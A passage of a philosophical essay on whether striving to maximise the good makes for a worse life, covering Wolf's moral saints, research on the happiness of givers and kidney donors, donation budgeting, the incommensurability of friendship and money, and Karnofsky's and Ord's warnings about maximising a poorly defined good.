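Robert Adams (1984), in *Saints*, objects that actual saints are nothing like the ones Wolf describes. Many people found Gandhi offensive because he was very truthful rather than very nice, and St Francis was eccentric and joyful. Adams thinks Wolf goes wrong by assuming that a perfect person must make every action as good as possible. We don't normally think someone has a moral failing because she takes a half-hour nap instead of doing something praiseworthy. Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at the hospital he ran in Africa, and played it even before he realised that this would help him raise money.

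Adams attributes the difference to religion. Wolf's saint faces endless needs with limited resources, so he has no time for anything that doesn't have to be done, while religious saints trust in a divine goodness that is more than enough for every need. Since God presumably cares about beauty as well as morality, a composer like Bach could also be a saint. Adams agrees with Wolf that morality alone is too narrow to deserve a person's total devotion.

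This defends saints but not maximisers, because a utilitarian can't assume that God will look after the people she fails to help. She must also count Schweitzer's hour at the piano as wrong unless it made him more useful than spending the hour any other way would have.

*What Moral Saints Look Like* (Carbonell 2009) offers a more recent counterexample in Paul Farmer, an American doctor and anthropologist whose organisation, Partners in Health, runs clinics for some of the world's poorest patients. He took no salary from it, slept no more than four hours a night and walked for hours to visit people at home in rural Haiti. He was also very funny. When a patient offered him unpasteurised milk in a dirty bottle, he thanked her profusely in Creole, then told his biographer in English that he couldn't wait to drink it.

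Carbonell thinks Wolf's picture seems plausible because we confuse two motives. Someone who wants above all to do "the moral thing" may well be tiresome, but Farmer wanted to cure sick people. When his biographer remarked on his schedule, he answered that if he worked less, someone would die who didn't have to.

She also argues that Wolf's saint would defeat his own purpose, because constant calculation would waste his time and wear him out. If he took Railton's advice instead, he could play golf and tell jokes, and we would no longer find him so unattractive.

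Farmer is good evidence that devotion needn't make people dull, but he didn't consistently maximise the good. He gift-wrapped a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic patient at Christmas, and he sent a Haitian boy to Boston for surgery at great expense. These gestures are part of what makes him attractive, but the money would probably have done more good if spent on tuberculosis drugs. Carbonell concedes that if a saint is someone who responds only to moral reasons, nobody as interesting as Farmer could be one.

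### Duties to oneself

Another reply is that Wolf's view of morality is too narrow. Her saint cares only about other people, but we may also have duties to ourselves, including a duty to develop our talents. A man who neglects his gift for music in order to raise money for others would then be less than perfectly moral, and a real saint would have a fuller life.

Wolf discusses a duty of this kind in Kant's ethics. She answers that we hope people will dance or do algebra because they love it, not out of respect for the moral law. She also thinks it would be wrong to blame someone for having bad taste or an unbalanced life. Her first answer isn't decisive, because a duty to have interests needn't be one's reason for pursuing them. A man might take up the cello because he thinks he has let himself become dull, and a year later be playing only because he loves Bach. But this doesn't help utilitarians.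 Under utilitarianism, his playing counts only for the well-being it produces, so he would still have to go back to his fundraising.

### Admirable, meaningful and good for its owner

None of this settles whether a saint's life is good for the saint. Wolf objects to the kind of person the Loving Saint is, however happy he may be. She points out that self-interest and morality coincide for him, but she still thinks some of us would have reason to be sorry if our children became like him.

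A life is admirable if it deserves our esteem, meaningful if the person is engaged in something worth doing, and good for the person living it if it goes well for him. A life can have one of these qualities and lack another. A Rational Saint who spends forty years nursing patients he dislikes leads an admirable life but may be miserable throughout. A man who enjoys his garden and crosswords may have a life that is very good for him, though few people would admire it.

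Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, discusses an example from Christian Barry and Holly Lawford-Smith that similarly separates happiness from sacrifice. A miser may be distraught at giving away a little money, while a doctor who treats poor people in hard conditions loses no happiness because she is living her dream. The doctor has clearly done more for others, although it hurt her less.

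Whether the Loving Saint's life is good for him depends on what well-being is. He may have one of the best possible lives if well-being consists of pleasure or getting what one wants, but if it consists of a list of goods, he may lack several of them. In later work, Wolf suggested that good art and philosophy benefit us because they are good, which implies that a saint who never has time for them misses something even if he doesn't mind. A review of her essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that her examples, such as reading *Middlemarch* and practising the cello, are nearly all of excellence. The reviewer hesitates to say that her own life is better than that of a woman with a cognitive disability who enjoys juicy apples and walks in the park. If simple pleasures count for that much, a saint who enjoys his lunch and his walk to the clinic may be missing less than Wolf thinks.

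Some people who try to do as much good as they can report that it suits them well. In *Excited altruism* (2013), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that starting the organisation had involved no sacrifice. He found the work more interesting than his old job in finance, and it made his life feel more meaningful. He added that he wasn't willing to give up everything else he valued for it.

### Whether giving makes people happier

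In *Doing Good and Feeling Good*, Rhoads and Marsh (2023) review a large body of research and conclude that helping others makes the helper happier, with consistently small to medium effects. By the usual convention for effect sizes, the average helper would be happier than roughly 58 to 69 per cent of people who hadn't helped.

In the best-known experiment, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave people $5 or $20 and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on others were happier afterwards. A later study, which the researchers had preregistered, found the same result. Surveys of about 1.4 million people in 161 countries also link giving, volunteering and helping strangers to greater life satisfaction, but this is partly because happy people help more.

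Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, also found that toddlers looked happier after giving than after receiving. *Cooking for others is food for the soul* (2026), which combines four studies of more than 1,500 people, found that people felt better while they were cooking for others. But those who did it more often weren't consistently happier in general, so helping may feel good at the time without making a person's life happier overall.

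Whether people feel free to refuse also matters. In one study of everyday helping that Rhoads and Marsh describe, people reported greater well-being only when they had chosen to help. The maximising rule requires whatever help does the most good. A Loving Saint might not notice the pressure, but a Rational Saint would, and these results suggest that he would get less pleasure from giving.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

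Giving a kidney to a stranger is a much greater sacrifice than spending an experimenter's $20 on a friend, since it involves major surgery with about a 1 in 3,000 risk of death. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 people who had done this with 58 similar people who had not. The donors were more inclined to agree with utilitarians that we should help everyone impartially, but they were no more willing to harm one person for the sake of others, which is the part of utilitarianism that troubles its critics most.

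Mamode, Norton and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to and outcomes of unspecified kidney donation in the UK*, recruited 837 prospective donors, of whom 373 donated. According to King's College London's *Kidney donors who give to strangers do just as well*, 45 per cent of these donors gave to strangers and the rest to people they knew. A year later, the two groups didn't differ in well-being, distress or regret. In an earlier Dutch study, *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation*, Pronk, Zuidema and colleagues (2023) interviewed 106 people who had given to strangers. They reported satisfaction with donating, but also stress with people around them and a slower recovery than expected.

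The British study compares donors with other donors, so it can't show whether donating made anyone happier. A 2026 study from South India, *Psychosocial Health and Quality of Life Among Living Kidney Donors*, compared donors with non-donors of the same age and sex. The donors scored lower on emotional well-being, 62 against 71 on a 100-point scale, although the two groups had similar overall mental health scores. But this study wasn't specifically about people who gave to strangers, and donors whose relatives have kidney failure have other reasons to be unhappy.

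Hospitals also screen donors and turn some away. The British researchers found distress among people who had wanted to give a kidney to a stranger but didn't. And nobody will ask a donor for their other kidney, whereas a maximiser faces continuing demands.

### Ten per cent and beyond

MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, defend a much weaker principle than Singer's. They argue that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to help others effectively, and that this would reduce their well-being little, if at all. Aloyo reports their estimate that an average American with 10 per cent less income is about 0.1 points less happy on a ten-point scale. The pleasure of giving might offset this loss. Mogensen (2014), in *Giving without sacrifice*, had already argued that people tend to overestimate how much events such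 as losing income will affect their happiness.

The estimate fits a common finding. Layard and De Neve's *Wellbeing* reports that the logarithm of income predicts well-being very well in a whole range of surveys, as in the simple model of Singer's donor. If giving away a tenth of one's income costs 0.1 points, then giving away a fraction $g$ costs about

$$-0.95\,\ln(1-g)$$

points. Carrying this formula well beyond 10 per cent gives the following figures:

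| Share of income given away | Loss on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.4 |

On this curve, modest giving looks almost painless but extreme giving looks terrible. Singer's donor, who goes from £60,000 to about £659, would lose more than four points. That figure deserves little trust, because someone who chooses poverty for a cause may feel quite differently from someone who has no choice.

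Even the figure for 10 per cent is uncertain. It comes from comparing people with different incomes, and Aloyo points out that losing money usually feels worse than never having had it. He also describes a school secretary who takes home $3,333 a month in New York, where a one-bedroom flat rents for about $2,700. The secretary earns more than the median American but would find it hard to give away $333 a month. Aloyo knows of no research on people who give away a tenth or more of their income that allows for how their preferences differ from everyone else's.

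The best evidence about people who give far more than that is biographical. The Nation's *The Beauty and the Costs of Extreme Altruism* reviews *Strangers Drowning*, Larissa MacFarquhar's book of profiles of such people. One of them, Charles Gray, urged everyone to live on $1,200 a year, which was then an equal share of the world's income. Another, Julia, struggled over whether having a child would be a misuse of resources.

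A third, Stephanie, had worked for GiveWell and later came to believe that self-loathing had caused her extremism and her shame at not doing more. That is close to what Wolf suspected of the Rational Saint, though one case can't show how common such motives are. Stephanie still couldn't refute Singer's argument, but she no longer thought she needed to. If Wolf is right, she could agree that giving more would be morally better and still have good reason to live differently.

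## Weighing every choice against its alternatives

Suppose the world became so much richer and fairer that a maximiser had to give away only a twentieth of her income. That would not be a crushing sacrifice, but she would still have to be able to justify every pound and every hour she kept against its best alternative use. This might spoil much of what she had left, because there may be things we can't fully enjoy, or can't have at all, while we keep asking whether something else would be better.

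### Haute cuisine and the monitored hobby

Wolf raises this worry about gourmet cooking in *Moral Saints*. She thinks no plausible argument could show that making a *pâté de canard en croûte*, a duck pâté baked in pastry, is the best use of the work and ingredients that go into it. She writes that any justification for haute cuisine rests on "the decision not to justify every action against morally beneficial alternatives", which a moral saint will never make. Wolf expects high fashion and interior design to fare no better, and very possibly the fine arts too.

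A maximiser has to give up the pâté because it compares badly with the alternatives. Wolf thinks comparing can also damage the activities a maximiser is allowed to keep, such as a hobby that makes her more useful. In Wolf's view, having to monitor the hobby restricts "not only the extent but also the quality" of her attachment, and only weak and rather peculiar passions could survive such monitoring.

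This second point leads to an argument that doesn't depend on how much the maximiser gives up:

1. Some goods are available only to people who don't keep comparing them with the alternatives.
2. Someone who tries to do the most good with every pound and every hour has to keep comparing.
3. So she can't have those goods.

Comparing a good with its alternatives could spoil it in two ways. First, it could be distracting. A man who spends a concert working out what his ticket money would have bought for a village clinic doesn't hear much of the music. Second, his attitude towards the concert could spoil it even if he never lost concentration. Similarly, a consequentialist's friendships are conditional, and a friend might mind having the friendship reviewed every year even if the reviews never interrupted their time together.

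Defenders of maximising will again separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure, and say that if comparing does harm, a good maximiser will do less of it. A simple model shows how much less. Suppose each review of how she lives costs her $c$ units of well-being in spoiled enjoyment. Suppose also that her mistakes build up between reviews, so that $n$ reviews a year leave a yearly loss of $a/n$. The total cost is

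$$C(n) = cn + \frac{a}{n},$$

which is lowest when $n = \sqrt{a/c}$. If $c$ is 1 and $a$ is 16, she should review her life four times a year, at a total cost of 8. Reviewing it every day would cost about 365.

So a maximiser who can choose when to compare will do it fairly rarely, which avoids most of the distraction. The attitude remains, though, since she still weighs her friend against the alternatives four times a year. The model also applies only if she can stop comparing when she wants to, and someone who has trained herself to compare everything may not be able to.

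### Friendship and money

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to compare certain things is part of having them at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes his example, in which someone offers you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thought their indignation expresses the judgement that companionship and money are incommensurable, by which he meant that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

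Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs Raz's reasoning with her own example, in which an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Under the shared conventions that define friendship, a friend refuses the offer and resents it. Her refusal shows how highly she values the friendship, so it must reflect some belief about friendship and money. She can't believe that the friendship is worth less than the money or just as much, because then refusing wouldn't show any special regard for it. If she believed that it was worth more, she ought to be happy to buy a friendship at the right price, and she isn't. The only remaining possibility is that she believes the two can't be compared. Raz concluded that people who think they can be compared are not mistaken, but are incapable of having friends.

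Chang doesn't accept this. She thinks Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar, and it's hard to see how thinking so could disqualify her from being Eve's friend. Being willing to sell the friendship for a box of sweets would disqualify her, but comparing its value with money is different from being willing to sell it. She also imagines someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. When that person forms an opinion, it can't determine whether all their past friendships were real.

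Chang also points out that if friendship can't be compared with money, then money can't be compared with friendship either, so it's unclear how believing this would honour friendship in particular. She suggests that a friend may instead regard the friendship as "emphatically better" than the million dollars, meaning that it would still be better however many dollars the billionaire added. We refuse to buy friends partly because it's impossible. A rich and lonely woman who could trade her yacht for a life with a friend in it would be sensible to do so.

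These objections leave Raz with the weaker claim that a friend won't sell the friendship. This is still a problem for someone who would give up any friendship for a slightly greater total good, but it doesn't show that comparing friendship with other goods is harmful in itself.

Chang notes that by "money", Raz and others who argue like him implicitly mean ordinary market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise, and not a life-saving operation. A maximiser would spend the billionaire's million on something more like the operation, and at $4,000 a life it would save about 250 children. Most of us would be indignant at the thought of selling Eve for a car. It's much less clear that we should be indignant at losing her to save 250 children, and Eve herself might think less of a friend who refused the money without hesitating.

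Few of the maximiser's choices resemble the billionaire's offer. She has to choose between dinner with Eve and an evening's volunteering, or between living near her friends and taking a more useful job elsewhere. Raz himself allowed such exchanges. He thought it an insult to take cash for not seeing someone, but not to move away for a better-paid job. He reasoned that companionship and work are both parts of a life, and that people may strike their own balance between them, though some balances show a lack of loyalty. If he was right, a person can weigh a friendship against other things and still have it, as long as she gives it enough weight.

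Elizabeth Anderson gives a different reason not to compare. Suppose the only way to save your dying mother is to give up a friendship. Anderson thinks you would ask what you owe your mother and what you owe your friend, and that you would have no good reason to rank the two by their overall value. Chang replies that people can compare two things without measuring them in the same units. But Anderson seems right about how most people would think, and an experiment described in the same encyclopedia entry gives her some support. Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas asked people to choose between ordinary goods, money, and things such as friendship that lose some of their value when traded. Participants tended to choose the last kind, and found the choice easiest when the alternative was money. The researchers took this to mean that people follow a rule in such cases instead of calculating.

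A maximiser could adopt the same rule because it led to better friendships and more good, but, like Railton's Juan, she would still know why she had adopted it.

### What people say about living this way

In Vox's *The perils of trying to optimize your morality*, the journalist Sigal Samuel, who calls herself "a recovering optimizer", describes what trying to weigh everything was like for her and her friends. She stopped working on a children's novel because she suspected it wouldn't be useful to anyone. One friend wrote down what he did in every fifteen-minute block of his day. Another spent months looking after her partner's dying mother, then rang Samuel in tears because she might not have made the woman's last days as happy as possible.

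*Things I didn't feel that guilty about before getting involved in effective altruism*, a post on an online forum, lists seven sources of guilt, including wanting a permanent job, not wanting to move abroad, and wanting a child. The sixth is burning out, because it wastes time and sets a bad example, and the seventh is feeling guilty. The writer adds that they are doing all right, and that much of the feeling is sadness at not having an unlimited budget for altruism.

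Julia Wise, a longstanding member of the effective altruism movement, had seen the same thing in newcomers. In *You have more than one goal, and that's fine*, Wise (2019) describes people who come to their first event nervous that someone will turn "the harsh light of cost-effectiveness" on everything they do. She says many members do think cost-effectiveness should govern their whole lives, and that she once thought so too.

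In the comments on Wise's essay, Raemon doubts that resting only to work better afterwards helps, because people often can't stay emotionally healthy while treating their own health as a necessary evil. If a woman swims only to be fit for work on Monday, and checks after twenty lengths whether she feels refreshed yet, she is treating the swim as part of her job. Railton's tennis player, who played better once he stopped thinking about winning, avoided this problem by coming to love the game. It's harder to see how someone could learn to love resting while believing that each hour of it must be justified by better work later.

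Another commenter, kbog, disagrees. He says that when he thinks he shouldn't buy a mocha, he simply doesn't buy it. Sometimes he buys one anyway, decides it was a mistake, and gets on with his day. In his view, the people who write about moral anxiety are the ones who feel it, so their advice may not suit everyone else.

That is a reasonable warning about all of this testimony. Samuel says she has a perfectionist streak, and she spent a year crying over a break-up because she feared she had lost her optimal soulmate, which has nothing to do with impartial concern for strangers. A person like that might suffer under any ideal. The accounts do show that some people find it very hard to stop comparing once they have started, and so can't follow the model above and compare only four times a year. We can't tell from them how common this is. Kbog thought the question needed proper psychological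 research.

### Evidence from psychology

Researchers have studied maximising, but not in people who are trying to do the most good. In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues reported on a questionnaire that measures how far people maximise in their own lives, rather than settle for what is good enough. In seven samples, those who scored higher on maximising tended to be less happy, less satisfied with their lives, and more prone to regret and depression.

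This doesn't show that maximising makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may also find it harder to settle for a good enough option. The questions were mostly about everyday matters such as shopping, jobs and what to watch on television, where people want the best for themselves. Later researchers found that the questionnaire measured several things at once. Low well-being was linked mainly to searching endlessly through alternatives and finding it hard to decide, and much less to having high standards. If the same holds for morality, a maximiser's trouble comes from the constant searching and not from how much good she hopes to do. That would support the defenders of maximising, who say she can keep the aim and search less.

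DeVoe and House (2012), in *Time, money, and happiness*, used three experiments to test whether putting a price on time makes it harder to enjoy. Thinking about their income as an hourly wage made participants less happy with a pleasant experience. In one experiment, participants listened to an enjoyable piece of music, and those who had thought about their hourly wage were more impatient and enjoyed it less. But some of those who had thought about their wage received a small extra payment for the time they spent listening, and according to the British Psychological Society (BPS), they enjoyed the music as much as people who hadn't thought about their wage.

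If this result were sound, it would fit the argument well. A person who knows what her hour could have earned would be too restless to enjoy it, and would relax once somebody paid her for it. But Connors, Khamitov, Moroz and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *Time, Money, and Happiness*, repeated the music experiment and didn't find the effect, either in the separate attempts or when they combined the samples. They concluded that the effect can't be considered robust, at least when researchers produce and measure it in this way. DeVoe's published response, *Replications with MTurkers who are naïve versus experienced with academic studies* (2016), considered whether online participants had already been in many such studies. People who have done dozens of them may well respond differently, but we would still need a better experiment before trusting the original result.

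The psychological case for the argument is therefore weak at present. Thinking about alternatives during a concert plausibly spoils it, as most people can confirm from their own experience. But nobody has shown that occasionally thinking about what one's time is worth does lasting damage.

### One decision a year

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who is married to Wise, worked out a remedy that many donors have found appealing. In *Keeping Choices Donation Neutral* (Kaufman, 2013), he estimates that donating $50 to a malaria charity gives someone an extra year of healthy life. At that rate, the $10 spent on a pair of socks could instead give a stranger about ten weeks of good health. He thought that weighing every purchase like this would make him miserable.

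He and Wise therefore divide their money once a year into an amount to give to the most effective charity and an amount to spend as they wish. When he later buys socks or a musical instrument, he knows the money wasn't going to charity anyway, so nobody's life depends on whether he buys them. He calls such choices donation neutral. They began using the system in 2009, and when he described it in 2013, it had mostly worked well.

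Other possible sacrifices, such as becoming a vegan or giving a kidney to a stranger, complicate the system, so he converts them into money. Suppose the couple plan to give $20,000, and he estimates that a year as a vegan does as much good as a $100 donation. If he becomes a vegan for the year, he gives $19,900 and spends the other $100 on himself. Others are no better or worse off overall, so he only has to ask whether he would rather have the $100 or keep eating cheese.

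In effect, Kaufman fixes the amount of good he does for others and then makes himself as happy as he can. If $G$ is the good he does for others and $H$ is his own happiness, he chooses

$$\max H \quad \text{subject to} \quad G = G_0,$$

whereas a utilitarian would maximise $G + H$. The two can give very different answers. If he could do 40 more units of good for others at a cost of 1 unit to himself, a utilitarian would tell him to do it. Under Kaufman's rule the question doesn't come up until next January, because it would take him above $G_0$.

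Whether this is a better way of maximising depends on how Kaufman sets $G_0$. If he sets it at the highest level he can sustain without wearing himself out, the rule is a decision procedure that a utilitarian could recommend. If he sets it lower because he also wants a happy life for its own sake, he is using something like Scheffler's prerogative, applied once a year. He asks how he can accept that other people need his money more than he does "without giving up on being happy myself", which sounds more like the second case.

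In either case, he still has to make the trade-off in January. Keeping another $1,000 for the year means that strangers lose about twenty years of healthy life between them, and he calls the decision "hard and distressing". But he makes one difficult choice instead of several hundred, and he makes it when he isn't also trying to enjoy a concert. He may also choose better, since it's easier to see what $1,000 could do than to feel the importance of a few dollars at the till. This solves most of the problem with comparing if the problem is distraction, but it doesn't help someone who is troubled by the fact that other people lose their health because she keeps her comforts.

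The system also depends on not reopening the question. Kaufman says that the money he keeps isn't going to charity regardless, but this is true only because he has made up his mind. He could still write another cheque in March. That isn't dishonest, and people rely on settled decisions all the time. But a maximiser in his position who learned in March of a charity ten times as effective as any he knew would have to reconsider.

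He admits that he doesn't see how to deal with things that would make him only somewhat unhappy, such as taking a better-paid job he likes less or hosting more meetings than he would like. This gap matters more than he suggests, because these are choices about how to spend his time. Friendship and music take hours as well as money, and a budget for money doesn't tell him whether he may spend a free evening with a friend. He could put a dollar value on the evening, as he does with veganism, but then he would be pricing time with friends to avoid having to weigh small purchases such as socks.

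### Pledges and separate goals

Someone who pledges 10 per cent of her income for life doesn't even have to decide each year how much to give. Kbog, who otherwise thinks people worry too much about the strain of altruism, agrees that shared standards like this one help. But he insists that the standard itself must be justified by its consequences, which is roughly how rule consequentialists think.

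A pledge works only for someone who believes that keeping it is enough. A man called Jay, replying to the list of guilty feelings, added not wanting to donate more than 10 per cent. People were dying of malaria, he could save them, and he called his excuse for not doing so "pretty lame". He had a clear limit that settled how much he would give, but he still wasn't convinced it was right and went on comparing.

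Wise's remedy is more fundamental, because she denies that all her choices serve a single goal. She wants to improve the world, but she also wants to enjoy her children, be a good wife and feel close to her friends, and she doesn't regard these as ways of improving the world. When a friend raises money for a sick uncle, Wise gives to support her friend. The money comes from the same budget as coffee with friends, so she doesn't have to pretend that the uncle is the best cause in the world. She has a separate budget for doing as much good as possible, and she compares charities as rigorously as she can when deciding where to give it.

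Wise's answer accepts most of the argument. She maximises with part of her money and time and doesn't try to with the rest, so she never has to ask what else she could have done with the money or time that went on pancakes. Kbog objects to this because it departs from maximising. He thinks it is often sensible not to calculate the cost-effectiveness of daily life, but that having final goals besides the good of everyone needs a philosophical defence. He asks why he should care more about Wise's family, or her local arts organisation, than about anyone else.

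Wise could reply that she isn't asking him to care about her children as much as she does, only pointing out that he probably has people of his own. But his objection shows that her essay describes a life without proving that it is permissible. The essay also leaves open how big each pot should be. When a reader asked her about this, she advised people to spend some time noticing others and let that inform their budget, without trying to pay attention to them every day. In 2021 she added that she did think significant resources should go towards improving the world, and that her essay might push some readers in the wrong direction. Someone who gives almost nothing could use the essay to feel better about giving so little.

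### Trade-offs that nobody looks at

A person who never compares her options is still choosing between them. If she spends $50 on dinner, she can't spend that money on bednets, even if she has never heard of them. A defender of constant comparison can therefore say that comparing options doesn't create any trade-offs, and that people who dislike it mostly dislike the conclusions it leads to.

Comparing options can also make life easier. Kaufman (2015), in *Applying the 'Best Tradeoff' Argument Generally*, argues for judging any sacrifice by whether the same trouble could do more good elsewhere. He lists several that he considers not worth making, including taking cold showers, buying fair trade products, and not using the tumble dryer. He agrees that some of what he does harms others, but thinks he can do more for them in other ways that demand less of him. Someone who felt drawn to every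 good cause and never compared them would have to make these sacrifices too, or feel bad about not making them.

He also quotes Michael Dickens's warning that people use this argument against becoming vegan and hardly ever against anything else, which makes it look like an excuse. Refusing to compare can also be an excuse, because someone who says he never weighs his pleasures against the alternatives may not want to know what he gives up for them.

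One reply to the list of guilty feelings takes a position between these. Its writer considers awareness of trade-offs among the most valuable things effective altruism can teach, but thinks people should learn it gradually, along with the conviction that they are allowed a good life. It took the writer a decade to stop making plans that didn't include one.

Trade-offs exist whether or not we think about them, but how often we should think about them is a separate question. A doctor knows that every minute she spends with one patient keeps another waiting. She would be a worse doctor if she thought about the waiting room while a patient was describing his symptoms, or if she never thought about it when planning her week. The people waiting can fairly object to a bad timetable, but they have much less reason to object to her listening properly to a patient.

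A donor can treat her own life in the same way, and then most of the plausible part of the argument from constant comparison no longer applies to her. But she still has to compare her options at some point, and her comparison can only be as good as her estimates of what each option is worth. Kaufman's figure of $100 for a year as a vegan depends on how much the suffering of farm animals matters compared with the death of a child, and setting aside a day each January to think about that doesn't make it easier to work out.

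## Maximising a good that one cannot define or measure

Where a donor's money does the most good can depend on how much the suffering of farm animals matters. In *Worldview diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky compared malaria nets with campaigns to persuade companies to stop keeping hens in cages. On his figures, saving a year of human life with nets cost about $100, while each dollar spent on the campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages. If this made each hen's life 25 per cent better for two years, the campaigns bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for a cent. They would then have done 10,000 times as much good as the nets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, but none if hens don't suffer in a way that matters.

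More research on nets or cages wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what counts as good. Six years later, Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, argued that such disagreement makes the central aim of effective altruism (EA) dangerous:

1. Maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is really sure that it is the right thing to maximise.
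2. Effective altruists aim to do the most good, but they can't reliably define or measure the good, and they disagree deeply about what it is.
3. So unless something restrains them, they will tend to sacrifice things that matter.

### How a wrong target does harm

The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped to found effective altruism, explains how maximising can do harm in *Toby Ord on the perils of maximising the good that you do*, a 2023 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. People who want more of something usually start with the steps that achieve a lot and require little sacrifice. Someone who takes up running at first gets faster, fitter and happier together. If she cares only about her times, she eventually runs out of easy improvements, and the remaining steps save a second or two but wreck her career or her marriage.

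Ord compares this to government targets for hospital waiting times. Suppose a manager has 100 hours of staff time to divide between treating patients quickly and treating them well. Each good has diminishing returns, so that $x$ hours spent on speed produce $\sqrt{x}$ units of value, and the remaining hours produce $\sqrt{100-x}$ units through better care. The true value of what the hospital does is

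$$V(x) = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100 - x},$$

but the manager measures only speed.

| Hours spent on speed | Value of speed | Value of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 84 | 9.17 | 4.00 | 13.17 |
| 96 | 9.80 | 2.00 | 11.80 |
| 99 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

If the hospital starts at 4 hours, the target does a lot of good at first. The total rises until the manager reaches 50 hours, then falls, but it stays above its starting level until she reaches 96. The last hour does the most damage, adding only 0.05 units of speed and removing a whole unit of care. She still has no reason to stop, because her figures are improving.

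But Karnofsky's first premise is too strong, because maximising a slightly wrong target may do very little damage. If care mattered only a tenth as much as speed, the best possible total would be 10.05, and a manager who ignored care completely would still reach 10. The danger depends on how important the missing good is, as well as on how hard one maximises.

Whether maximising a measure does harm also depends on the kind of errors it contains. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form holds depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that harm is more likely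 when the distribution has a "long tail", meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. For example, a donor might rank a thousand charities by estimated good per pound. If a few of the estimates are wildly wrong, the top charity may well owe its place to an error, and a donor who maximises estimated good will give it all the money.

### Opposed factions and broken promises

Karnofsky expected that if effective altruists pursued their aim without reservations, they would, among other things, form factions with opposite goals. Some think that the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others, who care most about preventing suffering, think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximised, they would have reason to treat each other as enemies.

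He also expected dishonesty, because it isn't obvious whether a utilitarian should keep a promise that stands in the way of her best project, or exaggerate to win donations for an excellent charity. He thought that even if 80 per cent of utilitarians in the movement chose honesty, the other 20 per cent would give it an unusual number of deceivers. Since honesty works better when it is common, some of the 80 per cent might then change their minds. He expected maximisers to be bad friends and partners too, and to lose interest in anything not clearly connected to their goal.

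Karnofsky didn't think this described the people he knew. In his experience, most effective altruists took a job at an unusual organisation, gave an unusual amount to charity, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. He thought they had high integrity "more despite utilitarianism than because of it". In his view, ordinary moderation and a mixture of values keep them decent, and they don't get these from the theory.

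Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said that he was making money in order to give it away, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Ord told 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried was a committed utilitarian before he had heard of effective altruism, but added that he didn't know Bankman-Fried's real motives. The case looks like what Karnofsky feared, although many people who never tried to maximise the good have also committed fraud. Karnofsky later said that he would now offer much less comfort in his essay.

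### Whether a better maximiser would avoid the danger

In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Michael_PJ found this kind of argument odd, because if blindly pursuing a target leads to worse outcomes, that is a good consequentialist reason to decide another way. NunoSempere thought that better calculations could solve some of the problems, and that people should rely on the calculations once they were good enough. Others asked how anyone would know when that was. This is difficult to answer. In the hospital example, even perfect records of waiting times would not measure the quality of care.

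In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, Chappell (2024) gives the utilitarian a better reply. If someone shows you a proof that 1 equals 0, you can be sure it contains a mistake even before you find it. Similarly, though with less certainty, a rough calculation in favour of theft is more likely to be wrong than the rule against stealing. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 tempting thefts would do more good than harm, and that a woman relying on such calculations would approve all 5 but also, by mistake, a tenth of the others. She would approve about 105 thefts, about 100 of which would do more harm than good. If she can't tell which are which, and the harms are similar in size to the benefits, never stealing is her best policy by the utilitarian standard.

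Karnofsky agreed that nearly any plausible goal gives people reason to be trustworthy, but he doubted that anyone could argue this compellingly enough to persuade nearly everybody who adopted the goal. One commenter thought his worry was self-defeating, because utilitarians can see the bad effects of lying as well as anyone. Another, kokotajlod, answered that in practice many of them don't. He added that people will rightly hesitate to trust someone who says she ought to maximise the good and that doing so always happens to require honesty.

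Chappell replied in 2025 that a thorough utilitarian can still have real integrity. That seems true of the woman who never steals, provided she treats the rule as settled and doesn't reconsider it at each new temptation. But a person who lends her money can't see how firmly she holds the rule. He wants to know that she will repay him even if she comes to believe that a charity would use the money better, and her theory gives him less assurance of this than a plain belief that debts must be paid would.

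### Hedging between views of the good

A commenter called Ardenlk suggested that one of Karnofsky's two premises, that we are confused about the good, might make the maximising described in the other safer. People who know that they are confused about the good will hedge, choose options that look good on several views, and avoid alienating others who might correct them.

The hospital model supports this. Suppose the manager thinks there is an even chance that care matters as much as speed and an even chance that it doesn't matter at all. The expected value of spending $x$ hours on speed is then

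$$\sqrt{x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100 - x},$$

which is highest at 80 hours. If care turns out not to matter, she gets about 8.9 units instead of 10. If it does matter, she gets about 13.4 instead of 10. She hedges because she is maximising, not because she has stopped.

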